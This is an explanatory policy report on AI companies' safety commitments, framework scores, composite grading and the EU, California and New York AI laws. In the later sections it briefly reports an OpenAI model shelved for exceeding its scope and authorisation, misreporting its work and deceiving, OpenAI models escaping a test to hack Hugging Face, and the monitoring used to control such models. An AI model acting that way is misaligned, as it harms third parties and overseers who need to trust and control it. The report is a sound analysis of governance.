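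## Uneven compliance across AI companies' safety commitments

In July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and three other AI companies agreed to eight voluntary safety commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments cover several dimensions of safety, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limits to the public. Companies can show much more progress on some of these than on others.

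### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the commitment about research on risks to society became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. News reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count.

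The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent). Apple, which had signed five months earlier, scored lowest, with 4 points (13 percent).

The 16 companies averaged only 17 percent on securing model weights, which works out to 8 of 48 possible points. The three indicators for this commitment cover cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. Eleven companies earned no points. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned 8 of a possible 15 between them, or 53 percent, although each scored at least 60 percent overall.

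Some of the zeros probably don't matter much. Wang and colleagues note that the White House asked for the same commitments from companies with very different businesses, including some that largely don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. Meta's zero is harder to dismiss because Meta develops large models. It had publicly released the weights of its main models, so stealing them would be pointless, but the commitment also covers unreleased weights.

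### What twelve safety frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These scores measure written plans rather than actions, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The researchers also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

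Nearly every company was weak in three areas. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has identified yet, because their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. All scored below 25 percent on risk tolerance, which means stating how much risk is too much, such as a maximum yearly probability of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. Companies tended to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Their plans for a model that escapes human control mostly described research they hoped to do.

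Stelling and her co-authors also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For example, if one company scores 80 and 10 percent on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20 and 60 percent, their averages are 45 and 40 percent, but the peer ceiling is 70 percent. The overall peer ceiling for the 12 real frameworks is 54 percent.

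| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 39% | 17% |

The peer ceiling roughly indicates which gaps are due to difficulty. The typical company scores low on governance even though others in the industry have already written much better rules. For example, only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of a risk executive, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits, though they could probably appoint an auditor. In risk analysis, even the best practices together score only 39 percent, so difficulty is a more plausible explanation there.

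### How an overall grade hides a weak area

A single score lets a company offset weak performance on one commitment with strong performance on others, much as a fleet average lets a carmaker offset less efficient cars with more efficient ones. In the White House study, weight security accounts for three of the 30 points, so a company could show no evidence of protecting its model weights and still score 90 percent.

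The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the same property. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six domains on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get each company's overall score. The table shows five of the companies.

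| Company | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety | Lowest of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | F | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | F |

Meta ranks above Z.ai, a Chinese developer, because it did better on risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. But Z.ai got a better grade for current harms, which covers privacy, the handling of serious incidents and models' results on safety tests. A school choosing between their chatbots might reasonably prefer Z.ai's, despite the company's lower overall grade.

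An average can also hide a company's failure in one domain. Anthropic has a D+, worth between 1.3 and 1.7 points, in existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling AI systems at least as capable as people. If the company abandoned all of this work and got an F, its overall score would fall by a sixth of those points, or 0.28 at most, leaving it with at least 2.38 points, a C+. Under the rule that IIHS adopted for its crash tests in 2024, where the lowest result sets the overall rating, Anthropic would fall from a D+ to an F.

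The index does less harm than a legal standard with the same formula would, because the institute publishes every domain grade and no company has to reach a passing grade. If governments or large customers began to require a C overall, companies would have a reason to raise whichever grades took the least work. Information sharing counts as much as existential safety toward the overall grade, and publishing a document usually takes less work than learning to control a powerful model.

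The index also leaves out weight security because companies disclose too little for the experts to judge it. A company could raise its grade by moving staff from security to any subject the index covers.

### Several explanations for the same low score

A single year's scores don't show why companies did badly on weight security. Companies may have moved effort to other commitments (displacement) or never put much effort into weight security (neglect). They may also have worked hard on a difficult problem without solving it, or solved it without disclosing that they had.

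Suppose a company had 10 people testing its models and 10 protecting their weights in 2023, when it promised to improve its testing. By 2025 it has 20 testers. A researcher who reads its website finds a lot about testing but nothing about security. The table shows what a researcher with access to the company might find.

| Explanation | Security staff in 2025 | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 6 | Similar companies that made no promise about testing still have 10 |
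| Neglect | 10 | Similar companies also still have 10 |
| Difficulty | 20 | Hired intruders still manage to reach the weights |
| Secrecy | 20 | Hired intruders fail, but the company publishes nothing |

Displacement may have occurred even at a company that stayed at 10 if similar companies grew to 15 over the same period, so comparing it with them is essential.

The White House commitments can't provide that comparison. Companies signed at different times, just as German banks moved to the new capital rules at different times, but 15 of the 16 signed within about two months. Each company also signed all eight commitments together, so none promised to improve testing without also making a promise about security. And because the White House set up no monitoring or penalties, companies were under little pressure to shift effort from one area to another to comply.

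Secrecy is an especially plausible explanation for the low security scores, because describing defences in detail may help a thief, and only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish information. Secrecy explains the gaps in safety frameworks less well, because a company can promise to search for unknown dangers, or name the executive responsible for risk, without telling an attacker anything useful.

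Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they did anything they wouldn't have done anyway. Repeated scores would also help, but only if the scoring stays the same. Between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, OpenAI's overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index fell from C+ to C, while it took the lead in risk assessment. OpenAI may have shifted effort to risk assessment from other areas, but its grade could also have fallen without any change in its work, because the institute had added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the current harms domain and a new expert had joined the panel.

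No published study appears to have measured displacement inside an AI company. Such a study would need several years of figures for staff, money and computing power, broken down by hazard. The institute's survey covers companies' safety teams and repeats most of its questions in each edition, which is a start, but only five of the nine companies answered in 2026.

Outsiders can't always establish even basic facts about staffing. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

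### The hazards that OpenAI and Google DeepMind track

A safety framework directs a company's effort mainly through its list of hazards, because the company tests for those hazards and bases its safeguards on the results. OpenAI's list is in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was coming, but in September OpenAI was still linking to the 2025 announcement.

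OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds for each hazard. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to use, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power.

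In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Google DeepMind has a single document, the Frontier Safety Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, an update extended it to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) and the use of models inside the company.

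| Document | Hazards on the list |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; others |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |

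OpenAI's original 2023 framework also tracked persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do. The company removed that category in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy had gone from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI said it would deal with the problem in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse.

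There was a case for the change because persuasive chatbots are not always dangerous. Fortune mentions research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. OpenAI also continued some of the work. The Future of Life Institute credits it with regular reports on how it disrupts malicious uses of its systems. Removing persuasion from the list weakened a commitment, but it is unknown whether OpenAI also put less effort into preventing manipulation, and there is no evidence that it moved staff from work on persuasion to the hazards that stayed on the list.

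Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list, so difficulty is not a convincing reason for leaving it off. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its voluntary framework, but then included harmful manipulation in its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the two documents as together covering the company's practices.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

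OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, have left themselves room to do less if competitors do less. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In a February 2025 revision of its framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and wrote that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

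Critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. Stelling and colleagues point out more generally that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

The harm such a clause can do depends on the hazard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 60. OpenAI could relax its safeguards until they stop only 70 and still be more protective than the rival. If every attacker would have gone to the rival anyway, this changes nothing. Now suppose instead that each company's own model attempts 100 harmful actions, and the safeguards stop the same numbers as before. No attacker is choosing the weaker company, so relaxing OpenAI's safeguards raises total failures across the two companies from 45 to 70. The argument for matching a rival is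 much weaker for misalignment than for misuse, but OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between them.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model for a reason largely unrelated to the hazards on its main list. At the start of that month, it had announced that another model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to break into many well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance.

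That threshold seems to have increased work on misalignment. A model can carry out a cyberattack because a criminal asks it to or because it goes beyond its instructions, and OpenAI strengthened its protections against both. It isolated the model more strictly during development, monitored everything the model did, and introduced an alignment test that could block a model even from use inside the company. In the multitask model, k was probably negative here, since guarding against one danger required progress on the other. But Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent, which could take resources from safety work unrelated to cyberattacks.

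OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month and planned to follow it in October with an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the update. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI had also seen what it considered high levels of deception.

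OpenAI applied a separate minimum standard to the model's behaviour and accepted a delay to the update. It would probably have released the update sooner if it had treated good results on cyberattacks as permission to relax elsewhere. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

The decision is a counterexample to the claim that AI companies will always cut back on whatever their main thresholds leave out, but it was a fairly easy case. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI still had a leading product. OpenAI's customers also had their own reasons to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions. A harder test would be a model that pleases customers but endangers other people in a way that OpenAI's list doesn't cover. The company would have to look for that danger before it could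 hold the model back.

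## What European and American AI laws require, risk by risk

OpenAI could take persuasion off its list of hazards in 2025 because it had written the list itself. Laws in the European Union, California and New York now name some of the risks developers must address, though they let companies set much of the standard themselves. All three place duties on the companies that train AI models. They therefore avoid the kind of rule that backfired in Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model, a rule that applied only to the company adapting the product. The dimensions in this section are the risks a law covers and the models a company trains.

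### A limit on each risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), this currently means models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, as its chairs explain in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act.

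A company that signs must assess the risk that its model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, enable large cyberattacks, manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers, or escape human control. The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

For each of the four named risks, the company defines tiers, measurable levels of ability much like Anthropic's capability thresholds. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so the company has to plan for a more dangerous model than the one it has. It may go ahead only if it judges that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

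The Code therefore combines a limit on each risk with a limit on the total. Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster from each of the four risks, and 3 percent from all of them together. A model with risks of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5 percent fails even though its total is 2.1 percent, because good results on three risks can't make up for a bad one on the fourth. A model with a risk of 0.9 percent on all four also fails, because its total is about 3.6 percent.

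The main weakness is that the company chooses these limits and may express them in words instead of numbers. But it has to justify them, allow a safety margin and show the full framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Requiring this justification is a change, because *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' frameworks often don't give reasons for their thresholds.

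The Code also requires a company's management to give the people responsible for each risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report on each model must describe its testing teams' resources, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days of testing for most risks. If a company spent 30 days testing one model for cyberattacks and 10 days testing the next, the AI Office could notice and ask why. Outsiders have not had this kind of information about AI companies before, and the public still may not see it.

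### Published promises in California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new covered model.

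A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
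- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53 doesn't require companies to keep any of these risks at an acceptable level, either separately or overall. A company can release a model it has found to be dangerous and still comply, as long as its own framework allows the release and it reports its findings honestly. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't.

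New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, uses the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates a developer-funded office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and require companies to report more.

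| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue needed for the main duties | None, but smaller companies have lighter duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Must risks be acceptable? | Yes, each one and overall | No | No |
| Who sets the standard? | The company, which must justify it to the AI Office | The company | The company |
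| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

The European fines come from Article 101 of the AI Act, since the Code has no penalties of its own. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million. California would need to prove 600 violations to fine the same company that much.

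### Risks outside the definitions

These laws give a company with a fixed number of testers a reason to assign them to the risks the laws name. The European Code covers other risks only if the company itself identifies them as systemic, and the company can judge those risks by looser criteria than measurable tiers.

The American definitions leave out more than the European Code does. They don't cover manipulation, and they count only harm from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 200 users in separate conversations, no single incident would reach the threshold of 50. A cyberattack in which a hacker closely supervises the model also seems to fall outside the definitions, because they cover only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The European Code covers both manipulation and attacks in which a person uses the model as a tool.

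Naming a risk can also lead a company to restore a commitment it had dropped. Manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's 2026 framework for regulators, more likely because of the European Code than California's rules, since only Europe's list includes it. This is evidence that OpenAI changed its written commitments, but not that it changed how many people work on manipulation.

### Models just under the computing threshold

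A computing threshold gives a company a reason to stop just short of it, as with the chemical company that had forty-nine tonnes of chlorine. Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue plans to spend 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations on a product. Whether the American laws cover the model depends on how the company divides the work.

| How the operations are divided | Does the model count? |
|---|---|
| All 1.2 × 10²⁶ on one training run | Yes |
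| 0.9 × 10²⁶ on training, then 0.3 × 10²⁶ on further training by the same company | Yes |
| 0.9 × 10²⁶ on training, then 0.3 × 10²⁶ on further training by a customer | Probably not |
| 0.9 × 10²⁶ on training, then 0.3 × 10²⁶ on letting the finished model reason for longer | No |

California and New York count further training toward their computing thresholds, which closes the most obvious loophole. But each law applies only to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. If a customer does the last quarter of the training needed to pass the threshold, neither company seems to be covered. The laws also don't count the computing a finished model uses to answer questions, although longer reasoning can make the model more capable.

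The company might therefore put more of its development work into smaller models that rely on these methods. If it also moved safety testers from those models to the ones the law covers, that would be displacement.

Evidence on whether companies have avoided the European threshold is limited. AI Frontiers noted in July 2025 that the threshold covered every frontier model at the time, so the leading developers had not kept their best models below it. But they need large models to compete, and the Act's duties for these models did not begin until August 2025. The observation also doesn't cover their smaller products. A better test would be to look for an unusual cluster of models just below a threshold and compare their safety testing with that of similar models released before the law. A cluster alone wouldn't prove much, because companies have other reasons to build smaller models, such as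 lower running costs.

Regulators can respond if a threshold stops working. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as models above the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

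### Duties that a company can rewrite

A company in California can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could weaken its protections against one risk, keep its protections against the others and still comply. The public would at least have a record of the change, much like the records Anthropic keeps under its own policy.

California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to have outsiders test every model for five dangers but has them test for only four. Another says it uses outside testers when it finds them useful, and never does. California can fine the first company but probably not the second, even though the first did more testing. Michael Dickens (2026) warns in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* that requiring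 companies to follow their frameworks may lead them to publish frameworks that require little of them.

Companies that sign the European Code have less freedom to change their safety frameworks. They must keep them at least as good as the state of the art, explain every change, and give the AI Office the new version within five working days of approving it. A company could still argue that a weaker safeguard meets that standard, but it would have to persuade the AI Office.

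### Models judged similar to safe ones

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than the earlier model on quick tests of relevant abilities, and no known difference between the two is likely to raise the risk materially. The company judges each risk separately and doesn't need outside evaluators for any risk on which the model qualifies. If the model qualifies on every risk, the company can also skip the regular six-monthly updates to its report.

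This can be a good use of resources, because testers can spend more time on new models instead of repeating work on nearly identical ones. But small increases in risk can add up. The company may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk, and the Code doesn't appear to stop it from using each new model as the reference for the next. If each of ten models were 2 percent riskier than the one before, the last would be 22 percent riskier than the original. The company still has to assess each model itself, which should catch a large change, but outside evaluators might never see it.

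The original reference model may also have had less scrutiny than its successors. A model that was on sale before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without going through the Code's full assessment if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The Code separately exempts models from its security duties if they are less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. Thieves would usually gain little by stealing an exempt model. But when one company publishes the weights of a powerful model, every company with a weaker model can drop the protections the Code required. The Code also doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths, such as when one is weaker overall but better at designing viruses.

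### Enforcement in late 2026

European enforcement is at an early stage. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

SB 53 has already led to several disputes about OpenAI. In one, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company in February 2026 of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and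 be honest about it.

In September the group said OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The missing assessments don't prove that OpenAI skipped the work. It had strengthened its monitoring and alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders need the assessments to tell whether that was enough.

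A more serious case began when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

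California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance law long predates SB 53, which leaves companies' other legal duties in place. A company that meets SB 53's requirements but neglects other dangers can therefore still face a lawsuit, although perhaps only after something has gone wrong.

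### Whether weak laws help or hinder stronger ones

A weak law might make a stronger one less likely, because legislators can say they have already dealt with the problem. People might also mistake compliance for safety, as BP's managers mistook low injury rates for a sign that their refineries were safe.

New York offers some support for the first concern. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and had already agreed with the legislature to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought it closer to SB 53, which California had itself weakened after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell,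 2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90 percent, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. California's weaker law gave New York a model to copy, but Hochul might have demanded changes without it.

Dickens wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, but still supports weak laws. Governments could not enforce such a ban without knowing who can build advanced AI, and weak laws can help them find out. Safety tests and whistleblower protections can also reveal alarming behaviour while there is still time to act. Dickens would rather campaign for strong laws, but argues that publicly supporting SB 53 or the RAISE Act has little downside because neither was competing with a stronger bill. This argument is less convincing for New York's RAISE Act, because its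 amendments replaced a version with higher penalties.

Dickens found no clear evidence on whether weak laws lead to strong ones. Strong rules have followed weak ones in some cases but not in others, and where they did, a change in public attitudes could have caused both the weak and the strong rules. The most rigorous research Dickens found was a 1983 review of experiments on whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and such experiments are a poor guide to how legislatures behave.

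The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack gives supporters of weak laws a better example. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had previously opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". SB 53 gave legislators a text to amend, though the attack would probably have led to calls for regulation without it.

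There is less evidence about false assurance. OpenAI's confidence in its compliance in February was clearly not a reliable sign that its models were safe. But the attorney general still investigated and sued, so the law did not make him complacent.

The claim that weak laws provide useful information will be easier to judge from 2027, when California must start producing yearly reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints. Because the reports will contain only anonymised totals, they may show legislators that incidents are becoming more common, but not which company has relaxed its protections.

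## What the cases share, where they differ, and which designs limit displacement

AI laws are too new to show whether companies have relaxed their work on the risks those laws leave out. The records of the older cases are long enough to include the changes regulators made after companies responded. The table compares these cases with the AI cases.

| Case | What the rule or rating measures | Compensatory? | Protection elsewhere | Evidence | Later change |
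|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet fuel economy | Average fuel economy of a company's vehicles | Yes | Fell in other states | Moderate: simulations, never checked against real sales | Targets tied to vehicle size; fines set to zero |
| EU emissions trading | Total tonnes under a shared cap | Yes | Fell: other plants emit more | Strong on the mechanism, weak on its size | EU cancels some surplus allowances |
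| Bank capital ratios | Capital relative to risk-weighted assets | Yes | Fell: riskier loans | Strong that risk rose, weak that the ratio caused it | Leverage ratio and output floor |
| Crash tests | Protection in the seats with dummies | No | Mostly stood still | Good | Tests of the passenger's side and back seat |
| Model of two AI companies | Safety of the finished product | Yes, between the companies | Fell at the developer | Mathematical proof, no data | None |
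| Anthropic's scaling policy | Safeguards for listed dangers | More since 2026 | Unknown | Weak: mostly one insider's account | Public goals and risk reports |
| Scores for AI companies | Published evidence of safety work | The overall grades are | Unknown | Weak: no comparison group | More indicators in one index |
| AI laws | Named catastrophic risks | EU limits each risk and the total; US states limit neither | Unknown | Too early | New York amended its law before it took effect |

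In the first three cases, a company that did well on the measured part gained leeway elsewhere. A carmaker could sell another pickup, a power station could burn more coal, and a bank could earn more interest from a riskier borrower. But a carmaker that strengthened the driver's side of a car gained nothing by weakening the passenger's side. Compensatory standards therefore seem more likely to cause displacement, while separate tests seem more likely to leave untested parts neglected.

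The air pollution rules that Gibson studied are an exception. They didn't let cleaner air offset dirtier water, but water pollution rose anyway. American nursing homes are another. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after the government began publishing some measures of care, homes improved on those measures and got worse on unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut staff or other inputs, so they had probably redirected existing effort.

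By contrast, a later study of the same industry, *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025), found limited evidence that when inspectors cited a home for a specific failing, the citation affected the kinds of care it didn't cover.

### Thresholds, grades and overall judgements in AI

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. These thresholds resemble crash tests more than fleet averages because companies test each dangerous ability separately, so a model that can't help design a virus gets no extra allowance for hacking. If AI companies behave like carmakers, they will improve their safeguards against the listed dangers and leave their other safeguards unchanged.

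Displacement may still be more likely in AI than in crash tests. Carmakers could reinforce the driver's side without taking steel from the passenger's side, but an AI company can't use the same staff and computing power to test for weapons risks and manipulation at the same time. Carmakers also have years between redesigns, while OpenAI planned to update GPT-6 Astra a month after releasing it, which leaves little time to hire. But some safeguards work against several dangers, as OpenAI's monitoring did for cyberattacks and misalignment.

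Overall grades and overall judgements of risk are closer to fleet averages, but a fleet average has a unit. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies they studied stated its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. Without such a figure, a company can't calculate how much extra security would make up for weaker testing. It can still make that trade by judgement, but outsiders will find the trade harder to check than a carmaker's average.

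### When one hazard can offset another

Suppose an AI model has a 2 percent chance of causing a wave of fraud this year and a 1 percent chance of causing an attack on hospitals. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 2.98 percent

The company now moves staff from preventing the attack to preventing fraud, and the two probabilities swap.

| | Before | After |
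|---|---|---|
| Chance of fraud | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of an attack | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of at least one | 2.98% | 2.98% |
| Expected harm if each does 100 units | 3 | 3 |
| Expected harm if fraud does 100 units and the attack 1,000 | 12 | 21 |

A limit on the chance of any disaster would allow this swap in both cases, but a limit on expected harm would allow it only when the harms are equal. If the limit on expected harm were 12 units and the attack did 1,000 units of harm, a company that let the chance of an attack rise from 1 to 1.1 percent would have to cut the chance of fraud from 2 to 1 percent. Even if it eliminated fraud, it could let the chance of an attack rise only to 1.2 percent.

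Who is harmed also matters. If both disasters do 100 units of harm, the swap leaves total expected harm at 3 units but doubles the risk to hospital patients. The patients may reasonably object, even though bank customers are safer by the same amount.

The American sulphur market is a real example of unequal harms, because trading moved emissions to places with more people. The journal version of the study, *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017), warns against subtracting the extra health damage from what companies saved. The damage figure covers every plant in the program and compares the program with no trading, while the savings figure covers 761 generating units and compares the program with a uniform standard. Health damage was slightly lower under the program than under that standard. The study therefore supports weighting emissions by the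 harm they do, but it doesn't show that the market did more harm than good.

### Proposals for pooled or tradable limits on AI risk

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI developers a total amount of risk, called a risk budget, to divide among different dangers. A company that wanted to improve its model's coding could assign more of the budget to cyberattacks. Each danger would then have its own pair of thresholds, one for the model's abilities and one for the safeguards. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model that scores 60 percent on a hacking test needs a specified level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1 percent a year. If the company couldn't provide that security, it would have to stop development until it could. The company could shift risk between dangers when planning the budget, but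 a good result on biology couldn't later make up for a missed target on hacking.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that continually estimates how much risk comes from a deployed AI system's data, hardware and models. Each source has a budget, but their criterion compares only the total risk with the total budget. If each budget is 2 and the risks are 1, 1 and 3.5, the AI system passes with 5.5 out of 6, although the third source is 75 percent over its own budget.

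*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) suggests capping the computing power available for high-stakes training and issuing permits for it that companies could trade with each other. Developers that independent evaluators judge safer would need fewer permits for each unit of computing.

This could produce a waterbed effect. Suppose a company plans a training run of 50 units of computing and needs one permit for each. It improves its safeguards, and evaluators reduce its requirement to 0.8 permits per unit. The company now needs only 40 permits and sells the other 10 to a rival that needs 1.25 per unit. The first company's safety work has then allowed a company with worse safeguards to train with 8 more units. Total risk stays the same if the evaluators' ratings match the real danger, but rises if the ratings are too generous to the rival.

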